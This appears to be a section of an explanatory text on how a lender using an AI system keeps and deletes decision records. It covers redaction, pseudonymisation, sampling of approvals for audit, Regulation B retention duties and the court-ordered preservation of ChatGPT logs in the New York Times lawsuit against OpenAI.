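### Redacting before storage

The program could instead remove names, account numbers and other identifying details before it saves anything. From the first day, this limits the damage a breach can do, but the lender can't recover those details later, and some of them may be the cause of the error.

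Suppose the bureau returned the file of another person with the same name and a different date of birth. An officer with the full response could spot the mistake immediately. If the program had redacted the name and date of birth, the stored file would look normal, and she might conclude that the decline was justified. The redacted text also differs from what the model received, so it can't be used for an exact replay.

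Consistent pseudonyms preserve more information. If the program replaces each name or date with a code, and always uses the same code for the same value, the officer can see that the date of birth in the application doesn't match the one in the bureau's file. The lender would have to keep the table of codes separately under stricter access rules, and the records would remain personal data as long as the lender could reverse the codes.

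Automatic redaction also misses some personal data. If the software catches 99% of names and a record contains ten, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The lender would still have to protect the supposedly anonymous store as though it contained personal data.

Redacting at capture makes the most sense for details that could not help anyone review the decision, such as a password in a tool request. For other material, the lender can keep the full text under restricted access and redact each reader's copy. The officer might then see the applicant's date of birth but not the names of her colleagues.

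### Keeping full records only for some decisions

The lender could also store less by keeping complete records only for consequential decisions. Telling a customer when a branch opens doesn't require the same record as declining a loan.

Records of approvals matter too, even though applicants rarely appeal them. An auditor who suspects that the lender treats two groups differently needs to compare the declines with the approvals. Regulation B also covers approved applications, and an applicant who borrowed more than she could afford may later ask why the lender approved her.

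A compromise is to save everything for a short time, then keep full records of all declines and a random sample of approvals. Suppose the lender approves 80,000 loans and keeps 1% of the full records, or 800. If a fault affects one approval in 200, the chance that the sample includes at least one affected loan is

1 − 0.995⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

A 1% sample is good for finding faults that affect many people. But each borrower's record has only a 1% chance of being kept, so almost all the evidence about individual approvals is lost. Where Regulation B applies, the lender would have to keep the information it used to evaluate each application, and could sample only the rest.

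The initial period should be long enough for problems to appear, and ContextNest's planned 30 days for live data would probably be too short. The selection must be random or follow a fixed rule, since otherwise staff could discard the cases that looked bad.

### When a court stops deletion

The duties to keep and to delete records came into conflict when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The newspaper wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had generated for users, but OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The news organisations in the case worried that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their chats.

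On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output log data that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might have required it. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's duty to save new data under the order ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months. The data already saved remained available for the case, and OpenAI had to keep preserving data from certain accounts the news organisations had identified. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

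The order could not bring back chats that OpenAI had already erased, and it did not affect business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, for whom OpenAI had nothing to preserve. A lender with such an agreement couldn't expect a court order against OpenAI to fill the gaps in its own records.

A US order can also conflict with European law. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so an American court order doesn't qualify by itself. A company might rely on the exception for legal claims instead, but it would have to show that keeping each category of data was necessary for the claim, which is difficult for millions of conversations between strangers.

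US lenders face a smaller version of the same problem. Under Regulation B, a lender that learns it is under investigation or has been sued for violating the regulation must keep the relevant records until the matter is resolved, even after the 25 months have passed. A lender whose software deletes keys automatically must be able to stop the deletion on the day the notice arrives. If its store is organised by decision, the lender could keep only the keys for, say, the 500 declines that the lawsuit concerns and let the others expire on schedule. If it had mixed all its customers' data in one log under one key, it would have to keep everything or risk destroying evidence.
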